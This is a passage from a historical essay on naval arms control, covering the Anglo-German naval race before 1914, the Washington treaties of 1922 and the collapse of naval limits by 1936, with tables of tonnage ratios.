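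Many people in Britain disliked the idea too. Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, thought it dangerous to negotiate with such an unscrupulous adversary. Conservatives called the idea unworkable, and King George V agreed with the Kaiser that Churchill should drop it.

Churchill tried once more in the spring of 1914, when the German government invited a British squadron to the Kiel regatta. He hoped to go and talk to Tirpitz about the naval holiday, limits on the size of ships, and moving some of each fleet out of home waters. He also wanted each side to let the other inspect its shipyards, which he thought would reduce spying. Grey did not want Churchill conducting foreign policy and suggested that the naval attachés talk first. The prime minister backed Grey, and Churchill did not go.

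Inspection would have been easy by later standards, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that a naval attaché could visit. Keefer (2011), in *Great Britain and naval arms control*, argues that existing diplomatic practice and international law were adequate for a naval agreement, so the failure must have had other causes. The 1909 scare is evidence that attachés could not always tell how fast ships were being built, but the 1912 talks broke down over neutrality and the navy bill, not because either government feared cheating.

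### Germany turns back to its army

While Churchill was making offers, Germany was becoming less able to compete. The Agadir crisis had left its leaders feeling weak on land as well as at sea. Army bills in 1912 and 1913 added 166,000 troops, and spending on aircraft rose from 36,000 marks in 1909 to 26 million by 1914. Echevarria notes that German battleship output fell after 1912, and he dates the end of the naval race to the middle of 1913.

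The treasury resisted Tirpitz as well. Its head, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending, and his successor was just as stubborn. In the spring of 1914 Tirpitz asked for another 150 to 200 million marks to improve the fleet's readiness, and Bethmann held him off. By then even Tirpitz had concluded that more battleships would only help Churchill justify a larger British programme, though the Kaiser still wanted them.

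Tirpitz had already given ground on the ratio in February 1913, when he told the Reichstag's budget committee that Germany could accept Churchill's 16:10. The concession was small. If Britain had 48 ships, Tirpitz's original two-thirds would have given Germany 32, and Churchill's ratio would have given it 30. Churchill did not count ships paid for by the colonies and dominions, such as the battleship that the Malay States had donated, so the real gap was somewhat wider. But a difference of two or three ships can hardly explain by itself why the two countries had failed to agree.

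The British Foreign Office suspected that Tirpitz was trying to separate Britain from France and Russia, so it did not treat his statement as an opening. Tirpitz remembered the roles as reversed, writing in his memoirs that the British finally accepted a fixed ratio in 1913 after years of evading it.

When war began, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany would have needed 30 to reach two-thirds of the British total, and Churchill's ratio would have allowed it 28.

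### Restraint or defeat

In *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, Maurer (1992) argues that this was arms control and not just a German defeat. He compares the competition after 1912 to a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Players who meet repeatedly can reach cooperation through tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. Churchill used a lopsided version, starting from British superiority and answering each extra German ship with two British ones. In Maurer's view, leaders in both countries came to see that they gained from holding back.

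Bönker thinks the negotiations could never have succeeded, because neither government would sign an agreement that left it worse off. He regards the offers of a naval holiday as pure propaganda. Britain had won the race almost as soon as it began, but German naval leaders took years to admit it.

The evidence is mixed on whether Churchill's proposal for a naval holiday was sincere. Karl Max Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, reported that Churchill was completely serious about it. But in May 1914 Churchill told Grey and the prime minister that he did not expect Germany to agree, and that he hoped a refusal would help him against Liberals who wanted to cut the naval budget.

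On the larger question Bönker has the better case. If both sides had chosen restraint, we would expect both to have given up ships they could have built. Britain dropped two ships from a plan that still grew from 21 to 25, and its naval spending kept rising. The Kaiser wanted more ships until the end, but lack of money, the army's needs and the certainty of a larger British response stopped him. Churchill's rule still mattered, because it made that response predictable. *Britannia Victorious?* (Seligmann 2024) documents a report by Hugh Watson, the British naval attaché in Berlin, that British resolve had discredited Germany's big-navy party. That change took time, though. In June 1912 the German Navy League, a popular lobby with royal patronage, was already asking for five more armoured cruisers by 1917.

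Some historians of the Royal Navy doubt that Germany drove British policy at all, since Britain had an empire to defend and was also planning against other countries. Their argument is convincing for the years up to about 1906, and remains partly true of the Mediterranean after that, where Britain was planning a squadron to match Austria-Hungary's new dreadnoughts. But it is hard to reconcile with the eight ships of 1909, or with a building programme that Churchill calculated from the German navy law.

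### Fear, ambition and July 1914

Britain and Germany feared each other a good deal, as rivals do in a spiral. Germans remembered that in 1905 a junior Admiralty minister, Arthur Lee, had talked publicly of striking before the enemy could read of the declaration of war. Churchill worried about a surprise attack on a scattered British fleet, and in April 1912 he wrote that neither country could easily see how formidable it looked to the other.

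Still, the deterrence model fits the naval race better. Tirpitz built the fleet to make Britain give way, which is why Echevarria treats the race as coercion rather than a security dilemma. British conciliation also strengthened German faith in the fleet, as the model predicts. The Kaiser took Haldane's visit as proof that his fleet was working, and in 1914 Crowe complained that every German from the emperor to the stable boy credited the fleet for better relations with England. Tirpitz still believed this after the war. British shipbuilding eventually weakened Tirpitz, whereas concessions on ships would probably have strengthened him against Bethmann.

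Britain's firmness over the naval race contributed to the rivalry on land. To keep enough battleships in the North Sea, Britain withdrew its battleships from the Mediterranean in 1912, and France moved its own there. The two governments agreed in writing that this did not oblige Britain to fight, but France's northern coast was now exposed unless the British defended it. Churchill warned that Britain was taking on the obligations of an alliance without its advantages. German leaders increasingly saw themselves as surrounded by their neighbours, and they put their money into the army. France and Russia enlarged their armies too, so only the naval part of the wider arms race slackened.

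Bönker argues that losing the naval race added to German elites' panic about their country's future as a world power, and that this panic made them readier to gamble in the July crisis of 1914. He does not think the race caused the decision for war. If he is right about the panic, Britain's success in the race may have made the continent more dangerous. In Richardson's terms, the grievance remained even though the cost of competing had risen.

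Relations between Britain and Germany had improved by then. Tirpitz claimed that the two countries were closer in 1914 than in 1896, when Germany had hardly any navy. They had also nearly finished agreements on colonies and the Baghdad Railway. But those agreements did not cover what Britain would do if Germany went to war with France, the question on which Haldane and Bethmann had failed to agree in 1912.

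## Why three navies agreed to scrap battleships at Washington, 1919–1922

Germany's defeat in 1918 ended its naval rivalry with Britain, but the victors were soon competing with each other. The United States and Japan were building large numbers of new capital ships, and Britain was preparing to do the same. In February 1922 all three signed a treaty that scrapped most of the new ships along with many old ones, and stopped almost all further building for ten years. Before the war, Germany had turned down a much more limited agreement offered by Churchill.

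### Three building programmes

In August 1916 Congress authorised 156 warships, including ten battleships and six battlecruisers. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" and kept the programme going after the war, partly to make Britain accept the League of Nations and treat the United States as an equal. The navy had put destroyers first during the war, so by the autumn of 1921 it had finished only one of the sixteen capital ships. The historian Thomas Buckley writes in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (edited by Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that the other fifteen were between 4 and 86 per cent complete.

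Japan's "eight-eight" programme called for eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. The Japanese navy had regarded the United States as a potential enemy since 1907. It was just finishing the *Mutsu*, which had 16-inch guns and was faster than any American battleship.

Britain still had the largest fleet, but its ships were ageing. After the war it cancelled three large battlecruisers, hoping the Americans would slow their shipbuilding too. They didn't, and in the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly decided to build again. Prime Minister David Lloyd George compared the decision to the one Britain had taken in 1914. He feared a naval race with the United States would create the same tension as the race with Germany.

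This was a three-sided security dilemma. American war plans required a fleet strong enough to cross the Pacific and defeat Japan, while Japan wanted one strong enough to stop it. Lloyd George worried that the winner might later turn on Britain. The United States also had little to gain from the race. Buckley cites an estimate that if all three countries had completed their building programmes, American, British and Japanese tonnage would have stood at 10:11:9 in 1928. The United States would have paid for fifteen more capital ships and been weaker relative to both rivals than it was under the treaty.

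### Budgets and voters

Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Wartime inflation explains part of the increase, but by 1921 the navy took almost a third of the national budget, and the economy shrank by an estimated 8 per cent that year. The navy minister, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, had won approval for the eight-eight programme, but by 1919 he was telling a parliamentary committee that Japan could not keep up with the United States. He later said he was at his wit's end.

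Britain's gross domestic product fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921. The government also owed a large war debt to the United States, which could demand harsh terms if the two countries fell out. Admiral John Jellicoe, whom the government had sent to survey the empire's naval needs, estimated that a Pacific fleet to match Japan's would need 16 capital ships and cost £14 million a year to run.

The United States could afford the race better than either rival, but Congress did not want to pay for it. After an expensive war and a short recession, voters wanted lower taxes. Buckley doubts that Congress would have paid even to finish the capital ships, let alone build the smaller vessels a battle fleet needs or fortify bases in Guam and the Philippines.

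Senator William Borah of Idaho turned this reluctance into political action. He had helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations, and he wanted to disprove Wilson's warning that a country outside the League would have to arm itself heavily. He called for a conference with Britain and Japan to cut all three countries' naval programmes, by half in his original proposal, and Congress backed his resolution by a huge majority. The new president, Warren Harding, sent the invitations even though he had campaigned for a big navy.

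Peace societies and women's organisations also campaigned for disarmament, and women across the United States had been able to vote since 1920. Buckley grants that pacifist agitation was at its peak but thinks most Americans cared more about taxes than about preventing war. The British press also pushed for cuts. Lord Northcliffe and his brother Lord Rothermere owned newspapers that usually supported naval spending, but in 1921 Northcliffe complained of "probably useless battleships" and Rothermere of government "squandermania". Lloyd George offered Rothermere the post of First Lord of the Admiralty.

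### Hughes names the ships

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921 before members of Congress and, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), some four hundred journalists. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised delegates who expected a welcome speech by reading out a plan that he and a few advisers had kept secret. The text appears with Harding's address in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

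| Country | New ships to give up | Tons | Older ships to scrap | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not begun. Nobody would start another capital ship for at least ten years.

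Hughes offered to scrap American ships before he turned to what the other countries should give up, which made it hard for them to call the plan a trick. The United States had already spent over $330 million on its fifteen unfinished ships, and they accounted for 57 per cent of the new tonnage on the scrapping list. Britain had not laid down any of its four new ships on the list.

The American offer was less generous than it looked, because Congress might never have paid for the ships. The United States had also not yet shown its sincerity by giving anything up, since it would scrap nothing unless the others agreed. But the British and Japanese could not count on Congress to stop the programme. Some of the ships were well over half built, and the United States had the money to finish them.

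Naming the ships to be scrapped also helped, because a government that objected had to say which ship it wanted to keep and why. Under a general promise to reduce armaments, the delegates would have argued for months over what counted as a reduction. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* said the Americans wished to "antedate" the naval holiday so that it would cover ships already under construction.

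Hughes based the ratio between the fleets on the strength each country already had, including the work done on unfinished ships, which came to roughly 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. He had concluded that if each navy argued for the fleet it needed, the demands would never stop rising. His own admirals, for example, wanted to finish the 1916 programme and have twice Japan's strength, but he overruled them.

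Finally, Hughes spoke in public. The next day *The Oregonian* reported that the delegates were "stunned", under the headline *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921). A government that rejected the plan would now have to explain why to taxpayers who had read about it in their newspapers.

Harding had prepared for a refusal. He told a journalist beforehand that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, but that if they wanted a race, "the United States is going to go to it". Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote in his diary that he did not expect Britain or Japan to accept. If they refused, they would take the blame, and Harding would have a better chance of persuading Congress to fund the ships. Hughes's proposal therefore served Harding's purposes whether or not it succeeded, which is one reason Hughes could make it so large.

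The American proposal went far beyond what the other governments expected. David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had assumed that the Americans would insist on completing the ships they had begun, and Britain was resigned to building between eight and twelve of its own. Japanese planners had considered everything from the full programme to a complete freeze, but did not expect deep cuts. John Maurer, in his chapter of the Goldstein and Maurer collection, thinks an ordinary negotiation would most likely have produced a managed build-up, in which the three countries agreed on how many new battleships each would add.

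### Japan's price for 60 per cent

Britain accepted the main points quickly. Churchill, by then colonial secretary, told the American ambassador that his hat was off and as high as he could throw it. The Japanese navy found the plan much harder to accept, because it had long insisted on a fleet at least 70 per cent as strong as the American one.

The ten percentage points mattered because naval planners commonly assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, which was slightly too little. If Japan had 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 67 per cent stronger, which was more than enough.

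Vice-Admiral Kanji Kato, the delegation's chief naval expert, thought that accepting 60 per cent would be humiliating and dangerous. Tomosaburo Kato, who led the delegation and was no relation, believed that a country with Japan's resources could never win an arms race against the United States, and that its security therefore depended on using diplomacy to avoid war with the Americans. According to the historian Sadao Asada, also writing in Goldstein and Maurer, he decided almost at once that Japan had to accept. When Kanji Kato went behind his chief's back and cabled his objections to the naval staff, he found that Tomosaburo Kato had already secured Tokyo's approval through a private channel.

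The elder Kato also cared more about bases than about the exact ratio. A fleet from Hawaii would need fuel and repairs by the time it reached Japan, and could get neither nearby without a defended base in Guam or the Philippines. He therefore offered to accept 60 per cent if the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Hughes could agree easily, since he didn't expect Congress to pay for such bases in peacetime.

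This trade reduced fear more than arguing over percentages could have. Each fleet would be strong near home and weak far away, so the Japanese and American navies could each defend their own waters but not threaten the other's. The trade left the places in between more exposed, above all the Philippines, which the United States would now struggle to defend.

### What the codebreakers added

American officials read Japan's diplomatic cables throughout the talks. Herbert Yardley ran a small codebreaking office in New York, later known as the Black Chamber, which the State and War Departments funded together. In his memoir, Yardley dates his first translations of the Japanese messages to February 1920. During the conference, his office sent Hughes decrypts that were one day to two weeks old.

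The most useful was a cable from Tokyo that Yardley's office intercepted on 28 November. The Japanese government told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and the United States, and set out a series of positions:

1. Ask for a ratio of 10:7.
2. If necessary, accept 10:6.5.
3. Failing that, accept 10:6, but keep the *Mutsu* in place of an older ship, the *Settsu*, and get an agreement to reduce or freeze Pacific fortifications.
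4. Avoid accepting Hughes's original 10:6 plan if at all possible.

Accounts differ on how much Yardley's decrypts helped the Americans. The NSA, the United States' signals intelligence agency, writes that the Americans "out-negotiated" the Japanese thanks to Yardley, and the U.S. Army also credits him with giving them a powerful position. Markle's *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (1985) is more cautious, finding that Hughes kept to the plan he had brought to the conference and that the decrypts mostly confirmed what he already thought.

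The dates support Markle. On 27 November, a day before the interception, Hughes told the American ambassador in Tokyo that he would stand by 10:6. The ambassador had already reported that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement and would not support its delegates if they took an extreme position. The final deal also matched Tokyo's third position, not its fourth. If Hughes had used the cable to press Japan as hard as possible, he would have held out for his original plan.

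So the cable at most helped Hughes refuse a 10:6.5 ratio. Under the tonnage totals in the final treaty, the extra half point was worth 26,250 tons, less than one full-sized battleship. The cable probably helped mainly by letting Hughes hold firm without much fear that the Japanese would walk out.

Markle also argues that the demand for 70 per cent originated with the delegation in Washington. Asada's evidence contradicts this, because a Japanese naval committee had already called the figure absolutely necessary in July 1921. Hughes learned from the cables that the government in Tokyo would give way, but they were poor evidence of how strongly the navy felt.

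### The terms of the Five-Power Treaty

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922. The full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Eventual capital-ship limit (tons) | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
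| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The other main rules were these:

- **Size.** No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.
- **Holiday.** Apart from specified exceptions, nobody could begin a capital ship before 12 November 1931.
- **Replacement.** After the holiday, a country could replace a capital ship twenty years after completing it, and could start building the replacement after seventeen.
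- **Scrapping.** A country had to sink a surplus ship, break it up or turn it into a target. For the first group, it had six months to make the ships unfit for war by removing guns, ammunition and other equipment, and eighteen months to finish the job.
- **Modernisation.** Owners could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines. The three largest navies could not fit bigger guns.
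- **Transfers.** Nobody could give or sell a warship to a foreign navy, which ruled out the method Chile and Argentina had used to dispose of theirs.
- **Bases.** The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same rule for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several other island groups. The ban did not cover Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands.
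- **Duration.** The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and then continue unless a member withdrew, which required two years' notice.

Several exceptions followed from Japan's refusal to give up the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had put on his scrapping list as an unfinished ship. Once Japan kept it, the United States completed two more battleships and scrapped two older ones, the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*. Britain had no ships of that generation under construction, so it got permission to build two battleships, later named *Nelson* and *Rodney*, in return for scrapping four old ones. It also kept the battlecruiser *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well over the new limit. Each country could turn two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers, as the United States did with the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

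Because of these exceptions, the fleets did not match the treaty's 5:5:3 ratio at first. After the agreed changes, the United States would have 525,850 tons of capital ships, Britain 558,950 and Japan 301,320, or about 5:5.3:2.9. They would reach exactly 5:5:3 only as new ships replaced old ones, and Buckley notes that full equality between Britain and the United States was not due until 1942.

France wanted a battle fleet as large as Japan's but accepted a smaller one because it had no major building programme to bargain with. It refused any limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which Hughes had also wanted to fix by ratio. Britain privately wanted more cruisers and was glad to let France take the blame.

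### The price of naval equality

In 1912 Britain and Germany disagreed over whether to settle political questions or naval limits first. In his opening speech, Hughes proposed handling both at once, with separate committees for naval limits and for the disputes in the Pacific and China, so that neither subject would delay the other.

The most awkward problem was Britain's alliance with Japan, which dated from 1902 and was due for renewal. Few Americans expected Britain to fight them on Japan's behalf, but the alliance gave Japanese expansion at least tacit British support. It would also have undermined the ratio, because with Britain at 5 and Japan at 3, an American fleet of 5 would face a combined strength of 8. Canada also wanted the alliance to end, because it feared being exposed if a quarrel between the United States and Japan drew Britain in.

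The Four-Power Treaty replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance. Britain, Japan, the United States and France agreed to respect each other's island possessions in the Pacific and to consult if a dispute arose. This let Japan leave the alliance with more dignity than if Britain had dropped it, and committed the United States only to talks. Lodge made the Senate vote on it before the naval treaty to show that the two were linked. About 25 senators voted against the Four-Power Treaty, but only one voted against the naval treaty.

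In the Nine-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy, Belgium, Portugal, the Netherlands and China promised equal access to trade with China, a long-standing American aim. Japan also agreed to return political control of Shantung province to China and to withdraw its troops from Siberia. These concessions suggested that Japan might be satisfied with what it had. Without them, Hughes would have found it harder to justify leaving Japan's navy dominant in the western Pacific.

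The settlement was weaker than the one between Chile and Argentina. The Four-Power and Nine-Power treaties provided no arbitrator and no way to enforce their terms, so they would last only as long as Japan's government chose to keep them.

### Limits without inspectors

The naval treaty did not provide for inspections. Buckley lists this among its weaknesses but dates most of the serious violations to the 1930s. Battleships were still as hard to hide as before 1914, because only a few yards were large enough to build them and their guns and armour needed specialised factories.

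The ten-year holiday made violations even easier to detect, because any large hull not on the short list of exceptions was a violation. Observers no longer had to judge how fast a rival was building, as they had in the scare of 1909. For each permitted ship, the treaty required the country building it to report the ship's main dimensions and the dates when it laid the keel and finished the work. Observers could compare these reports with what they saw in the shipyard.

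Cheating would also have gained little. One extra 35,000-ton ship would have added about 7 per cent to the American or British limit and 11 per cent to Japan's, and the other navies would probably have had years to respond before it was ready. Slow construction protected them against a sudden build-up better than a few inspectors could have. It protected them less against ships that were heavier than declared, because a ship's weight is much harder to judge from a distance than its existence.

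### Money, tactics and faith in the battleship

All three governments wanted financial relief, and the political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has argued that the treaty may have been irrelevant because no legislature would have paid for the ships. But Britain had decided to build despite its slump, and the American programme was well advanced. Maurer estimates that three of the American battleships could have been ready within eighteen months, and that seven more capital ships would have been over half finished within about a year. Governments find it harder to scrap a ship the nearer it is to completion, as the argument over the *Mutsu* showed.

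A shortage of money also cannot explain why they agreed to such deep cuts. The British expected a treaty that would let them build eight to twelve ships, but they got two, mainly because of Hughes's proposal. Public opinion made the proposal hard to reject, because voters had already forced Harding to call the conference and would have punished a government that wrecked it. Public opinion had less effect in Japan, where the government was guiding the newspapers and the elder Kato's judgement mattered more. In a cable of 1 December he warned that if the talks failed, Japan would fall below 60 per cent anyway.

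Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, argues instead that Britain agreed because its cabinet no longer believed battleships decided wars at sea. The battle of Jutland in 1916 had been a disappointment, German submarines had nearly cut off Britain's supplies, and both subjects caused public controversy in 1920. Lloyd George thought the age of the capital ship was over. If he was right, Britain gave up little by accepting equality with the United States in battleships.

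This probably made it easier for British ministers to overrule their admirals, but it does not explain the agreement as a whole. Harding still wanted his battlecruisers, and Japan risked the conference to keep one battleship. Governments that had lost faith in battleships would have had no reason to bargain so hard over the ratio. They also gave up most of the newest and most powerful ships they had under construction and kept many that had fought in the last war, which they would not have done if they had only wanted to get rid of obsolete weapons.

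## How the naval limits failed, 1922–1936

The limits on capital ships worked as long as they were in force. Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped the ships they had promised to scrap, and in 1930 they extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. But competition had moved to cruisers and submarines, and in Japan the officers who supported the treaty lost control of the navy to those who opposed it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

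### Cruisers take over from battleships

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. With battleships forbidden, every major navy built cruisers up to those limits. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, attributes the design of these "heavy cruisers" almost entirely to the treaty. Congress authorised eight of them in 1924 and another fifteen in 1929.

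The limit on battleships gave Japan a particular reason to want cruisers and submarines. The 10:6 ratio gave the American fleet more than the 50 per cent margin it was thought to need for an attack across the Pacific. But if the Americans lost one battleship in ten on the way, the ratio would fall to 9:6, a margin of exactly 50 per cent. In the mid-1920s Rear-Admiral Nobumasa Suetsugu worked out an "attrition strategy" in which large, fast submarines would wear down the American fleet before the main battle. The naval staff later gave heavy cruisers the same job.

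### Geneva, 1927

In February 1927 the United States invited the other naval powers to Geneva to extend the Washington ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain and Japan came, but France and Italy stayed out of the negotiations.

Britain and the United States had accepted equality in battleships, but they could not agree on what equality in cruisers meant. Britain had colonies and trade routes on every ocean, so it wanted seventy cruisers, most of them small. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted fewer, larger ships that could cross the Pacific. Britain would have been short of ships under the low total the Americans wanted, but the higher total it needed would have let the United States build a huge fleet of heavy cruisers.

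Japan and the United States were also heading for a clash over naval ratios. Before the talks opened, the American naval adviser Hilary Jones told the Japanese that if they refused a 10:6 ratio, the United States would get it through a naval race backed by its unlimited wealth. Admiral Makoto Saito, Japan's chief delegate, provisionally backed a compromise with the British that would have given Japan 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers. Navy vice-minister Mineo Osumi in Tokyo ordered the delegates to withdraw it and warned that Japan might have to "fight to the death". According to Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, this dispute stayed hidden only because the British and Americans wrecked the conference first.

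### London, 1930

Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) argues that the failure at Geneva helped prepare the way for agreement in London three years later. It also helped that both countries had new leaders. Herbert Hoover became US president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald became British prime minister in June. Hall thinks the limits could be extended only because the two men trusted each other. Both also had naval chiefs who would accept a civilian decision, and the start of the depression gave them another reason to cut spending. Britain lowered its demand from 70 cruisers to 50, and the United States settled for 18 heavy cruisers instead of the 23 Congress had authorised.

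The treaty set these limits, in tons:

| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan had come to London with three demands: 70 per cent of the American total, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. It came within a fraction of a percentage point of the first. It got the second only temporarily, because the Americans promised to leave three of their heavy cruisers unfinished while the treaty lasted. Japan would have about 72 per cent of the tonnage of the other fifteen. It got equality with the Americans in submarines, but only two-thirds of the tonnage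 it wanted.

Kanji Kato, who had opposed the 60 per cent ratio at Washington as a vice-admiral, was now a full admiral and chief of the naval staff. He called the offer the crust of a pie without the filling. He had a point, because his staff's strategy relied on submarines and heavy cruisers to wear down the American fleet, and Japan had made concessions on both.

France and Italy did not accept the new totals, because France refused to let Italy have an equal fleet. This left Britain bound by a fixed limit that two of its neighbours did not have. An "escalator clause" let a signatory exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it, but Hall says Britain chose not to use it against France and Italy for fear of upsetting the whole arrangement.

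### The treaty faction loses the Japanese navy

Tomosaburo Kato, who had accepted the Washington ratio for Japan, became prime minister in June 1922 and stayed on as navy minister. He hoped to open the navy ministry to civilians and to rewrite Japan's defence policy to fit the treaty, but he was already ill. In February 1923, Kanji Kato and his allies got official approval for a policy that named the United States as Japan's chief potential enemy and called a clash inevitable. The prime minister reluctantly consented and died that August.

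The Japanese navy then split over the limits. The treaty faction, strongest in the Navy Ministry, thought they protected Japan from a race it could not win. The fleet faction, strongest in the naval staff and among officers at sea, thought they were humiliating. The treaty had also damaged careers, and the naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Kanji Kato tried to make up for the missing ships with relentless night exercises. In August 1927, four cruisers collided during one of these exercises, causing 120 casualties. Kato told his commanders that the navy must drill even harder.

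Japan's factions disagreed less about what the country needed than about what to do if it couldn't get it. In 1928 a committee dominated by supporters of limits reported that the Washington treaty was on the whole good for Japan, because it tied two much stronger industrial powers to a fixed ratio. But the committee also called a 70 per cent ratio in smaller ships absolutely necessary.

In March 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi decided to accept lower limits in the London Naval Treaty than the naval staff wanted. Emperor Hirohito had urged him to conclude the treaty quickly. The staff argued that the emperor alone commanded the armed forces, and that the cabinet had usurped his authority by settling the navy's strength over their objections. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* recounts that the opposition Seiyukai party and right-wing groups joined the attack, but that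 public opinion and senior statesmen were behind Hamaguchi. Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October.

For a few months, Japan's acceptance of the 1930 naval treaty looked like a victory for civilian government. The Taranaki Daily News' *Japan and Naval Pact* (1930) carried a cable from Tokyo under the headline "Military domination broken", and Time reported that a crowd of 15,000 cheered the chief delegate when he landed at Kobe. But in return for its consent, the navy asked the cabinet for 500 million yen in new spending and would not go below 378 million. In July the Supreme Military Council had also told the emperor that the navy opposed renewing the treaty after 1936.

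In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year. In September 1931 the army began seizing Manchuria without the cabinet's approval, breaking Japan's promise at Washington to respect China's territory. In May 1932 naval officers murdered the prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai, even though he had led the Seiyukai's campaign against the London treaty. Three of the young officers in the plot came from the academy classes most affected by the Washington cuts.

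Osumi, who had blocked the compromise at Geneva, became navy minister in 1933 and forced the leading treaty officers into retirement. Keisuke Okada, the second prime minister after Inukai, was an admiral who had helped get the London treaty accepted. Yet his government gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934. His sympathy for the treaties had little effect once the fleet faction ran the navy, because a navy minister could bring down a cabinet by resigning.

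Japan walked out of a second London conference in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France then signed a treaty that capped the size of individual ships and required them to tell one another what they were building, but did not limit the size of fleets. Hall calls the treaty's terms "rules of gentlemanly conduct" for the race that followed.

### Ships heavier than declared

The Washington treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", their weight with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. This was fairer to navies whose ships had to carry fuel for long voyages. But as Naval Gazing (2018) points out, no ship was ever in that condition, so a foreign observer could not check the figure from how low a ship sat in the water alone.

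Japan declared the eight cruisers of its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes at 10,000 tons each, but Hall reports that each displaced about 3,000 tons more. If so, Japan had 24,000 undeclared tons, and its heavy cruiser tonnage was about 74 per cent of the American limit instead of 60, which gave it the ratio it had failed to win at London.

Italy cheated too. According to a message-board thread, *WWII*, the British found out in 1936, when an explosion forced the cruiser *Gorizia* into dry dock at Gibraltar and naval constructors saw the shape of her hull. The story is plausible, but the source is weak. In June 1934, Hitler did not want to reveal the true displacement of the ships that became *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, according to a document discussed in the Nuremberg testimony on the Battleship Bismarck Website. By early 1937, some British naval intelligence officers suspected that the new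 *Bismarck* was larger than Germany admitted, but their view was politically inconvenient, according to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site.

Rivals discovered some of the cheating within a few years, usually too late to do much about it. But the cheating did not bring down the system. Even 24,000 hidden tons came to less than one battleship, and Japan could build as much as it liked after giving two years' notice. In May 1936 the Japanese government falsely denied rumours that it was designing a giant battleship, but it laid down the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, only after the limits had expired.

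### A ceiling far above the German fleet

The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having any submarines, or battleships over 10,000 tons. By 1934 Germany was breaking the limit on battleships. In June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35 per cent of the British fleet's tonnage, and allowed it to have submarines.

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 allowed Germany 35 percent of British tonnage. Britain's limit for capital ships was 525,000 tons, so Germany could have about 184,000 tons, enough for five of the largest battleships the Washington treaty allowed. Versailles had allowed it six ships of 10,000 tons. The new limit was about three times the old one, and so far above the size of the existing German fleet that it restrained nothing in the short run. The agreement also legalized shipbuilding that Versailles had banned. According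 to the Nuremberg judgment reproduced by PHDN, Admiral Erich Raeder tried to excuse the orders he had placed in 1933 and 1934 by saying that the agreement was under negotiation.

Hall concedes that the agreement did not slow the German navy, but suggests that it may still have helped Britain. In his view, the British knew how large a fleet Germany was aiming for and did not fear it, so they did not panic and spend heavily on battleships, which left money for the air force they needed in 1940. This is possible, but it is a guess about what a frightened Admiralty would have done. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

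Britain also wanted Germany to accept the size limits of 1936. Germany refused unless the Soviet Union did the same, and the Soviet Union asked for larger guns, nine or ten 8,000-ton cruisers and no limits on its Far Eastern fleet. The Soviet Union settled for seven cruisers, but Britain agreed to most of its demands, so the rules became looser as Britain added countries.

### What the limits were worth

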